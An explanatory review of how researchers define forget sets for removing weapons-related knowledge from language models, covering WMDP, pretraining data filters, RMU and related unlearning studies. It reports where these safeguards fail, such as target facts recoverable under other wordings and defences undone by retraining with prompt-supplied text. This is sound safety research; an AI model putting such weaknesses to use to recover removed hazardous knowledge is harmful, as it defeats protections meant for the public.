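# Specifying the boundaries of hazardous knowledge for removal from AI models

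## What is a forget set, and why does it need a boundary?

A forget set is a collection of texts or examples that represents the knowledge a developer wants to remove from an AI model. The idea grew out of European data protection law, which gives people a right to make companies delete their personal data. Researchers asked what that right could mean once a company had already trained a model on the data. They have since applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

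Common safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, leave hazardous knowledge in the model and try to keep it out of the model's outputs. Removing the knowledge is more ambitious, and someone must first decide what to remove. The boundary is the rule that separates the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep.

### How a model acquires knowledge, and how to deprive it of some

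A large language model is a network of simple processing units. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines how strongly the units affect one another. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. When the network predicts a piece of text wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe this as lossy compression, in which the weights keep some of the information in the text and discard the rest. They also distinguish knowledge, which a model can use in any wording, from memorisation, where the model can only reproduce a particular sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". To study how knowledge forms, they trained small models on invented biographies and tested them on wordings that had not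 appeared in training for those people. The models first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was, then stopped improving for a while before they began to link particular facts to particular people.

A finished model does not store each document in a separate place. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), nobody can delete a piece of information from the weights the way they would delete a record from a database. Developers have two main ways around this.

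Pretraining data filtering removes chosen texts before training so the model never learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that checks each document against a list of terms, then passes the suspicious ones to a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into kinds. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. The models scored low on a public test of biology close to the hazardous kind, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and stayed ignorant through far more hostile retraining than models given safeguards after training. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Filtering is also slow to correct, because a mistake may show up only at the end of a long training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expense, error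 and slow feedback among filtering's drawbacks.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) give two reasons to use it even when developers can filter training data. Hazardous text often enters through web-scale data that developers cannot fully control, and filtering out a dual-use concept (one with both beneficial and harmful uses) would also remove its benign uses. Their own tests weaken the second reason, because four unlearning methods also struggled to suppress a concept's harmful uses while sparing its benign ones.

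### The objective, and what it leaves out

Alongside the forget set, unlearning needs a retain set: texts or examples that stand for the knowledge the model should keep. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss, L_f, falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss, L_r, rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. The developer picks λ, which sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. The goal is to reduce the influence of the forget set while preserving performance on the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign steadily lower probability to the forget texts and does nothing to preserve performance on other text. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary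 training on the retain set to limit the damage.

The developer's beliefs about danger enter the formula only through the choice of the two sets, so a method that minimises the sum perfectly has succeeded only with respect to those sets.

How much this matters depends on what the forget set is for. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. In what they call untraining, the forget set S is exactly the data to remove, and the ideal result is a model that matches one trained on everything except S. In unlearning proper, S is a sample of some concept or behaviour, and the ideal result matches a model trained without any example of it, including examples nobody put in S.

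The paper illustrates the difference with shapes. If two circles are removed from a training set that contains many, the retrained model still recognises circles because it can learn about them from the others. Untraining has worked perfectly, but it hasn't helped a developer who wanted the model to know nothing about circles.

Removing hazardous knowledge is a problem of the second kind, where a forget set that holds only some examples of a concept does not uniquely specify that concept. A forget set of cardiology papers could represent cardiology, medicine, or academic prose. In practice, which one it represents depends largely on the retain set. If the retain set contains papers on kidney disease, the forget set no longer represents medicine. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the retain set defines the effective forget set.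 But the knowledge to keep is everything else the model knows, which no one can list.

### Three steps that are easy to run together

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model takes three steps. People first define what is hazardous, then turn that definition into labelled text, and finally use an algorithm to remove the knowledge or a filter to exclude it before training. Most technical work concerns the last step, and success there is little evidence that the first two were done well.

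Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer wants to remove from a model all knowledge of the Challenger disaster, in which an American space shuttle was lost in January 1986. The developer writes the rule as "anything that mentions Challenger". Even if the labelling and removal are perfect, the model can no longer give the depth of Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific, or the year of the shuttle's first flight. Yet it may still give how many seconds into the flight the disaster occurred, because it learned this from texts that don't include the shuttle's name. Steps two and three went as planned, so both errors come from the rule.

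Peleg and colleagues ran a similar test with these same types of questions. They applied several unlearning methods to a small language model, first with an existing dataset in which the word "Challenger" appeared only among the things to forget. After every method except their own, the model gave a wrong or garbled answer when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". They then repeated the training with their own dataset, which includes near misses among the things to keep. With gradient difference, changing only the data reduced the share of target facts that some wording could still draw out from 16% to 4%. It also raised accuracy on the knowledge to keep from 23.8% to 45.2%, against 51.1% for the untouched model. Even with the new dataset, though, every target fact was still recoverable under some wording after another method, RMU.

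The second step is difficult even when the first is sound. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. They labelled single tokens (words or fragments of words) as well as whole documents, and needed a classifier that uses the context on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security.

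They acknowledge that the labels are a proxy. The classifier finds text that contains medical knowledge, but the goal is to find text that makes a model better at medicine, and the two do not fully overlap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says more generally that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

The proxy still worked well for medicine. Rathi and Radford's largest model did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It is less clear how well this would work for weapons knowledge, because medicine is an entire field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets the evidence so far as showing that filtering builds durable safeguards when it covers whole domains of science or engineering, but not when it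 targets niche scientific topics. If that holds up, a wider boundary would make the safeguard more durable but remove more useful science.

### Two ways to be wrong

A boundary can fail by keeping hazardous text (a false negative) or by removing permitted text (a false positive). Peleg and colleagues name the corresponding failures in the resulting model. Under-forgetting occurs when target knowledge resurfaces under different wording, and over-forgetting occurs when the model also loses knowledge outside the target.

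With a given classifier, a developer can usually miss fewer hazardous documents only by removing more harmless ones, and vice versa. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter so that they would miss as little as possible. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list of terms had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer sets it to remove uncertain cases too and has enough computing power for training.

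There is some reason to worry more about hazardous text that a filter misses than about permitted text that it removes. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents that occasionally contained short scraps of French, and that researchers could still draw basic French out of it. If a model can learn from scraps, a filter that catches nearly all the hazardous text may still not keep the knowledge out. But over-filtering to catch the rest causes more collateral loss (permitted knowledge that a model loses because it lies near the boundary).

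Counting mislabelled documents misses part of this. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes the "real" forget set, the passages that occur in the training data, from an "ideal" one that also covers paraphrases and statements that follow from them. A developer can label every real passage correctly and still leave the model with the same information in other words. A forget set can also contain things the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that trying to remove such material still changes the weights, which damages knowledge the model should keep without any benefit.

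### Why a person or a song looks easier to remove

Privacy and copyright requests seem to avoid most of this problem because they identify what to remove, such as a person's records or a particular book. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning for that reason, since it deals with identifiable data points. Hazardous knowledge can't be identified in the same way. Bogen and colleagues observe that topics like synthetic biology or chemistry are broad and under-specified, and that a model can put together something dangerous from innocuous material. Removing all of school chemistry to prevent that would be excessive.

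Bogen and colleagues also show that this contrast, though real, is easy to overstate. For example, if someone asks a company to delete pictures of them, it is unclear whether the request covers family photographs or a street scene in which they stand in the background.

The best evidence on this point comes from *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), which studies "forget set curation", the step from a request ("stop reproducing this song") to the data that an unlearning algorithm will work on. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The aim is deliberately narrow, in that the model should stop reciting a work but still be able to answer questions about it.

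Even so, the text of a song is scattered across the training data. Exact five-word runs found in one training corpus cover 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matches come from at least 147 documents. On the web, the lyrics also appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review about a sandwich. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matches text in a corpus that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

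Jha and colleagues then tested several curators, their word for procedures that turn a request into a forget set. Three of them searched training corpora for text overlapping with the requested works. With one unlearning algorithm across six models, these reduced the number of passages that the models could recite from the requested works by about 21% on average, and from unrequested works by slightly more. A fourth curator received the exact passages used in the test, which gave it an unfair advantage. It reduced recitation of the requested works by 99.4%, but also reduced recitation of unrequested works by 86.3% and lowered the models' scores on general tests by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

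Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text. The algorithm may also have taught the models to stop reciting in general, in which case the fault would lie partly in the removal rather than the curation. The choice of algorithm certainly matters. One group of search-based forget sets produced 10.5% suppression with one algorithm and 98.2% with another, but the second also suppressed 83.5% of the recitation it should have left alone. None of the combinations they tried was selective. Everyone agreed on the target of these requests, and the full text was available for comparison, whereas a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge starts with neither an agreed target nor a full text.

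Governments and research institutions have been restricting dangerous information for much longer than AI developers have, through official secrecy, export controls and the review of risky research. They had to put into words what counts as dangerous, which is the first of the three steps above, and they are worth studying here because there is a record of where their wording failed. Their rules restrict who may have access to information, whereas a forget set restricts what a model knows, whoever is using it.

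## How have AI researchers decided what goes into a forget set?

AI researchers took up this task late, and most of their work on weapons knowledge builds on a single dataset. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, along with texts for removing some of that knowledge from a model. WMDP is short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Researchers still use the paper's boundaries for hazardous knowledge, although the models tested in it are long out of date.

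Procedures for building a forget set differ in who decides what to include, what criterion they use, and whether they select whole topics, single documents, or individual terms. A procedure often starts with one of these units and ends with another.

### WMDP: from threat models to questions

In early 2024, companies and governments mostly tested models for dangerous abilities in private, and each test covered a few specific ways of causing harm. Li and colleagues wanted a public test for developing methods to remove hazardous knowledge, but publishing a collection of dangerous questions would help attackers.

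Academics and technical consultants began by writing a threat model for each field, describing how an attacker would proceed and where an AI model could help. The biology threat model covers planning an attack, then designing, building, testing and releasing an agent. The computer security one has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. The chemistry one runs from obtaining materials to using the weapon. The specialists then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The whole effort cost more than $200,000.

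The threat models contain judgements that other specialists might have made differently. Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that spread from person to person, because they believed these posed most of the new risk from biotechnology. They also included research on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. They acknowledged that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but thought that wide public access to it would bring little value and could do harm. A hospital researcher could reasonably disagree with that view, and the topic makes up 228 of the 1,273 biology questions. Throughout, they preferred to target offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols would hurt legitimate users.

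WMDP sorts knowledge into three hazard levels so that its questions are safe to publish. The lowest is general knowledge, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, which a model should keep. The highest is knowledge that someone could use directly for a weapon. Between them is expert knowledge, such as advanced virology, and WMDP tests only this level. It serves as proxy knowledge, which is close to the hazardous knowledge but less dangerous, and which developers remove or test instead.

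Li and colleagues chose the middle level by looking for three relations to the highest one:

- A precursor comes earlier on the same path. They reasoned that if a model loses published research on making pathogens more dangerous, it will also lose much of what it would need to help create a new one.
- A neighbour lies beside the dangerous item in the same topic. Chemistry topics contain questions of very different hazard, so the specialists collected questions from near the edge of what they could publish.
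- A component is one part of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon has several parts, and they wrote questions about the ones with mainly offensive uses.

These relations are not equally reliable. The precursor argument suits students, who have to learn things in order, better than language models, which may pick up an advanced fact from a text without having mastered what comes before it. The neighbour argument works only if removal spreads from the texts in the forget set to similar knowledge outside it. If removal spreads to the more dangerous neighbours, it will probably spread to the harmless ones too.

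Li and colleagues' one check on the proxy used 122 biology questions that they had withdrawn as too sensitive to publish during screening, which also included a review under US export rules. They tested one model, Zephyr-7B, on these questions before and after removing the middle-level knowledge. Both times, its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This supports the proxy, but only for one model, and the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones. A multiple-choice score also doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone build anything. Li and colleagues conclude only that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, since a model with a high score may still be unable to apply what it knows.

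### WMDP: from questions to texts

An unlearning algorithm needs text to train against, so the questions alone were not enough. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the questions' source papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For the retain set, they sampled papers from across general biology, excluding those in the forget set and any that contained keywords from the question topics.

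Although a question may depend on one finding in one paragraph, the forget set now took in the whole paper, including its statistics and its account of the disease. The set holds 24,453 papers, about nineteen for every question. O'Brien and colleagues, who later built their filter on it, note that Li and colleagues did not publish which questions came from which paper. An outsider therefore cannot check why a particular paper counts as hazardous.

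For computer security, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passages containing certain keywords. They then had Mixtral, an open language model, rather than a security expert rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept only those rated 9 or more. Their instructions to Mixtral made a finer distinction than anything in the biology procedure. A passage counted if it gave enough detail and clear enough instructions for a reader to carry out an attack, but not if it was only about the subject, as a textbook or a software licence might be.

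Li and colleagues also prepared retain sets for both subjects but did not use them. Their unlearning method, RMU, worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar text could restore the removed knowledge. They instead used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But a virology paper differs from a Wikipedia article in many ways besides danger, and the two sets gave the algorithm no way to identify which difference mattered. Li and colleagues report that the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

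The researchers removed no chemistry knowledge. They said the chemistry questions were useful for measuring hazard, but they were less certain that removal would justify the harm to a model's general abilities. The question categories suggest why. The largest, with 127 of the 408 questions, is general knowledge about materials and their properties. Others cover purifying and analysing substances, which are everyday work in a legitimate laboratory. One includes the ways people are likely to respond after an attack, which is closer to the defensive knowledge that the project otherwise tried to spare. A forget set covering all of this would probably have removed a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. The researchers therefore set the boundary in chemistry by the harm they expected from removal, and accepting their decision doesn't require thinking chemical weapons less dangerous.

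### Deep Ignorance: from papers to terms

O'Brien and colleagues needed a boundary that a computer could apply to about 410 million documents. They assumed that someone had already labelled examples of the knowledge to remove, used WMDP's biology papers as those examples, and derived two filters from them.

The first filter is a list of terms, which they made in three steps:

1. They prompted Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to extract specialised scientific terms from WMDP's forget papers. The main text gives the full 24,453 papers as the source, while the appendix gives the 15,231 that they had set aside for training the filters.
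2. They asked the same model whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. They kept a term only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in WMDP's two collections of biology papers.

This left 6,178 terms. Documents containing two or more of them went on to the second filter. The rest, more than nine in ten documents, stayed in the training data without further review.

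The 40% rule allows a term onto the list even if it appears more often in ordinary biology than in the hazardous papers, so the list also flags many harmless papers. When O'Brien and colleagues tested it on labelled papers, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 58% of the papers it flagged were hazardous. That share fell to 44% when they added web pages to the test.

The second filter is a classifier trained on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous. Most of their WMDP material was research papers, and a classifier trained only on papers may miss the same knowledge in a news report. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label a sample of web pages. They instructed Llama to label borderline texts as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical writing about COVID. They included WMDP's own forget set for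 computer security among the harmless examples, because this filter was only meant to catch biology.

The classifier gives each document a probability of being hazardous, and a person chooses the cutoff. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so they removed even documents the classifier gave little more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. In annealing, a shorter last phase of training on better text, this cutoff removed 4.96% of documents, while a cutoff of 0.5 removed 2.02%. The lower cutoff more than doubled the number of documents removed, even though the definition of hazard and the labelled examples were the same.

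O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with the strong filter, which uses the term list alone, and another with the weak filter, which adds the classifier during annealing. Before scoring the models, they had to fix WMDP's biology questions, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, when chance is 25%. Three language models had also answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. The researchers dropped those 405 and made a second version of the test that doesn't show the options and measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

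| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, no options shown | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

When no answer options were shown, both filtered models scored close to chance. The strong filter worked better on one version of the test and the weak filter on the other, so there is little evidence that removing the extra documents made the model much more ignorant. General scores hardly fell. However, O'Brien and colleagues left the exam sections on virology and medical genetics out of their separate check on harmless biology because these overlapped too much with WMDP, so that check cannot show how filtering affected the subjects nearest the boundary.

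The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text from WMDP's forget papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

Filtered models can still use information given in the prompt. To measure this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this. But none of the defences they tried withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt.

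The filters' accuracy on real training data is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues judged the labelling too large a job. They looked at samples instead and concluded that the filters probably produce many false positives. The removed texts included a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID and an exercise about monitoring drought. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, looked like mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the list of hazardous categories they gave to Llama, so readers can see how the filter works but not the full definition of what it was meant to catch.

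### Anthropic's filter: a written rule against labelled examples

AI companies have usually published much less. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Anthropic published a partial exception at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of recognising it.

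In two of the methods, the researchers gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a "constitution", a written statement of what content to flag, and asked it to judge each document. The two constitutions stressed different aspects of the subject. For another method, they trained a much smaller model on texts already labelled harmful or harmless. They also compared two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one. The two methods that needed the least compute were a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words, and a list of names that warrant caution, with each document scored by how densely the names occur.

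Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. For harmful ones, a version of the same model that had not been trained to refuse answered questions from WMDP. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the method flags, and has a maximum of 1. They did not score the list of names, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a constitution came first at 0.96, and the small trained classifier second at 0.94.

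Running the large model over the entire training data would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small classifier instead and tried adding other methods to it. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Given the large model's score, adding it as a second step should have helped, but the resulting AI model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filtering.

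Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that real web documents differ from the generated ones, so the F1 scores were a poor guide. The other is that harm is too nuanced to specify well in a prompt, and a classifier learns more about it from labelled examples. If the second is right, even a careful written definition of the boundary would leave out something that the examples contain. However, one comparison is weak evidence, and the first explanation alone could account for the result.

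Chen and colleagues settled on the small classifier alone. At their chosen cutoff, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. Since chance is 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little room for a large effect. They read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This gives some reassurance about false positives but none about hazardous text that the filter missed.

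### Forget sets that a model writes

All these procedures depend on specialists, and a developer would need different specialists for each new subject. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the work a language model could do. The user supplies only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity", and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divides it into ten subfields. For each subfield, the model writes twenty bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. It expands each of the 800 points into five textbook chapters. A program then splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

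A sentence enters the forget set because GPT-4o-mini associates it with the name of the field and because it is long. No one decides at any stage what is dangerous. A quarter of the bullet points are for elementary schools, and WMDP's specialists would presumably have put most of that material at the lowest hazard level, among the things to keep.

Zhu and colleagues compared these textbooks with WMDP's forget sets on two models, using three unlearning methods on each. Their score weighs the fall in WMDP accuracy and the change in general abilities equally. In biology, WMDP's set scored higher in five of the six combinations. In the most lopsided case, it cut a model's WMDP accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbook set cut it only to 49.2% but did less damage to general abilities. Results were closer in computer security, where WMDP's set led in four of six combinations, three of them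 by less than a point, and the textbook set won one by a wide margin. Zhu and colleagues call their sets comparable to the experts' sets, which seems fair for computer security but generous for biology.

Their other comparisons show that a poor forget set can fail to remove hazardous knowledge or can damage unrelated skills. For one baseline, they simply asked GPT-4o-mini for key facts about a keyword. Unlearning the biosecurity version of this set with RMU did not change one model's WMDP score. Another research group had built a computer security set more simply, by scraping relevant websites and filtering the text by length or keyword. Unlearning with that set cut a model's score on school-level arithmetic problems from 50.2% to 4.5%.

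The biology comparison also gave the experts' forget set an advantage over the textbooks, because the WMDP questions came from the same papers that make up that set. A different forget set might well have scored worse even if it captured the hazardous knowledge better.

Another problem with Zhu and colleagues' method, according to *From Domains to Instances*, is that GPT-4o-mini's textbooks may cover things that the model to be changed never learned and omit things that it did learn. The paper proposes an alternative, BiForget, in which the model to be changed writes its own forget set. The model first lists concepts in the field and writes about each of them. A second round of prompts then tries to draw out knowledge that ordinary questions miss. The process stops once new text adds almost no variety. For the Harry Potter novels, this produced a set half the size of earlier ones and closer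 to the subject.

The same paper gives a formal definition of a forget set for a whole field:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{\, x \in \mathcal{D} \mid \phi(x) = q \,\}$$

D is the training data, q is the field to remove, and φ is a function that assigns each text x to a field. Given φ, the forget set is the texts in D that φ assigns to q. Most readers would largely agree on which texts to assign to Harry Potter. In biosecurity, specifying φ means specifying the boundary of hazardous knowledge, but the definition assumes φ is already known.

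Having the model generate its own forget set reduces one source of error. According to *Confess What You Know*, experiments usually assume that the forget set matches what the model has memorised, and treat any decline in performance on that set as successful removal. But a set generated by the model still omits whatever it knows that the prompts fail to elicit.

### How far later work inherits WMDP's boundary

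*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes WMDP as a standard dataset for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Researchers reuse it at almost every stage. Even a new criterion can be based entirely on WMDP, as in *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

*Bergson* further trained O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's forget set. It then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's score on the repaired WMDP biology test. To check the estimates, it repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens, which raised the model's error on the test by 0.062. Removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This method selects text by its measured effect, so no one has to judge whether a passage looks dangerous, but it measures only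 the effect on WMDP's questions.

| Work | What sets the boundary | Unit of selection | What it takes from WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Terms and a classifier derived from papers | Document | Source of terms, labelled examples, retraining text, final test |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution and labelled examples | Document | Questions behind the harmful sample documents, final test |
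| Zhu and colleagues | A model's idea of a named field | Sentence | Sets for comparison, final test |
| *From Domains to Instances* | The target model's own idea of a field | Generated text | One of three tests |
| *Bergson* | Measured influence on a test score | Token | Most of the training text, final test |

Sharing one benchmark lets researchers compare methods and spares them from assembling their own specialists, which few groups could afford. O'Brien and colleagues built on WMDP and also improved it for later researchers by repairing questions in it.

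Agreement between these studies is weak evidence that the boundary is right. If the specialists of 2024 overlooked a dangerous area, a filter built from their papers would probably miss it too, and a test built from their questions would not reveal the mistake. Some gaps are deliberate. Li and colleagues left out additional material on releasing pathogens because it was too sensitive, and wrote that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology. Later researchers who rely on the public files inherit those omissions. Their only evidence that removing the middle level covers the omitted material is the test with 122 private questions.

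### Alternatives from 2026

Most of the newer work that doesn't use WMDP doesn't study weapons knowledge either. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a stand-in, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a general article with two sentences about medicine can stay in the training data without them. They found that this reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, while harming other abilities less. They first labelled tokens using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject. They then trained a classifier to reproduce the labels using little compute. People still have to decide which features count as medical, but they judge each feature once instead of judging every document.

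*DETER* (2026) also uses medicine, and questions whether one forget set is enough. Its method filters the training data and, during the same training, pushes the model away from predicting medical text. The classifier used for filtering needs to find everything medical, but the paper points out that the most useful examples to train against may not be the same documents. A developer would then have two sets to specify. A bad classifier would also affect both parts of the method, because the documents it misses remain in ordinary training, while harmless documents that it flags by mistake could become text that the model trains against. The study did not vary the quality of the classifier or the make-up of the second set, so how much either matters is still open. Its largest model was small, with about a billion weights.

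In their study of songs and books, Jha and colleagues propose testing the choice of forget set as well as the unlearning algorithm. Most benchmarks, including WMDP, supply the forget set and test only the algorithm. Jha and colleagues would also judge the forget set by unlearning with it and measuring what the model lost and what it kept, rather than by whether its texts look relevant. They could do this because anyone can compare a model's output with the lyrics of a song. For weapons knowledge, the closest equivalent to the lyrics is still WMDP's list of questions.

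## How much permitted knowledge is lost near the boundary?

Machine unlearning tends to remove permitted knowledge along with hazardous knowledge, and the subjects nearest the boundary usually lose the most. One cause is that defensive and offensive work in a field share vocabulary, syntax and technical concepts, as Ronchetti (2026) points out in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. A model therefore represents them in much the same way, especially in its earlier layers, and a change to the weights that damages one will often damage the other.

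The other cause is the retain set, because training protects knowledge only where that set contains text that draws on it. A retain set that covers history, sport and geography may contain little about how viruses copy themselves. The model can then keep its fluency and general knowledge while losing permitted knowledge close to the forget set.

### What RMU removed in 2024

Both causes are at work in RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU acts on activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute as it reads a text. It has two losses, one for each set:

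$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here x_f and x_r are texts from the forget set and the retain set, and L_f and L_r are their lengths in tokens. M_new(t) and M_old(t) are the activations of the changed model and the original model at token t, in one chosen layer. u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations along it.

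Training lowers the first loss by pushing the activations for forget texts towards a single large, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot use. It lowers the second by keeping the activations for retain texts at their original values. The number α sets how much the second loss counts. In practice, RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

The forget loss applies to every token of a virology paper, including the tokens that explain what a virus is. The retain loss protects only the activations that the retain texts produce. A beginner's question about viruses probably produces activations closer to those of the virology paper than to those of a typical Wikipedia article, so the forget loss affects them too.

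The scores of the model Zephyr-7B fit this account. All the tests are multiple choice, with chance at 25%.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary virology (part of MMLU) | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary computer security (part of MMLU) | 65% | 45% |

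The general score barely moved because virology is only one of its 57 subjects. If each subject counts equally, a 26.5-point fall in virology lowers the average by less than half a point. RMU removed about 97% of the model's advantage over guessing on ordinary virology, a permitted subject, compared with about 84% on the hazardous biology questions it targeted.

RMU still did better than the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of those on biology left the WMDP biology score at 43.8% and lowered the general knowledge score to 51.2%. RMU also spared college biology and college computer science, so its damage was concentrated in the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge.

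Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU removes too much, and connected this to the Wikipedia retain set, which doesn't specify exactly what to keep. They had prepared retain sets closer to the hazardous material but did not use them, and their reason implies that the set most likely to preserve virology knowledge was also the most likely to undo the removal.

### How far the damage spreads

Peleg and colleagues designed their Challenger test to measure distance from a forget set, which MMLU wasn't designed to do. They sorted related knowledge into 16 tiers by closeness to the disaster. The nearest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions. The table gives the share of questions that a small Llama model answered correctly after unlearning with the older dataset, which didn't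 include near misses among the things to keep. NPO is a method that treats the forget texts as answers to avoid.

| Method | Nearest tier | Next five tiers | Remaining ten tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 44.0% | 36.0% | 47.6% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| NPO | 16.0% | 20.8% | 38.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 37.6% | 44.8% |

RMU left the outer tiers almost unchanged and wiped out the nearest one. Yet for every target fact, some wording could still elicit it from the same model. A developer can therefore lose permitted knowledge near the boundary without thoroughly removing the target knowledge.

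Better training data helped most methods, including gradient difference (see the first section), but not all in the same way. With the newer dataset, NPO left 12% of target facts recoverable, down from 96%, but its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep also fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%.

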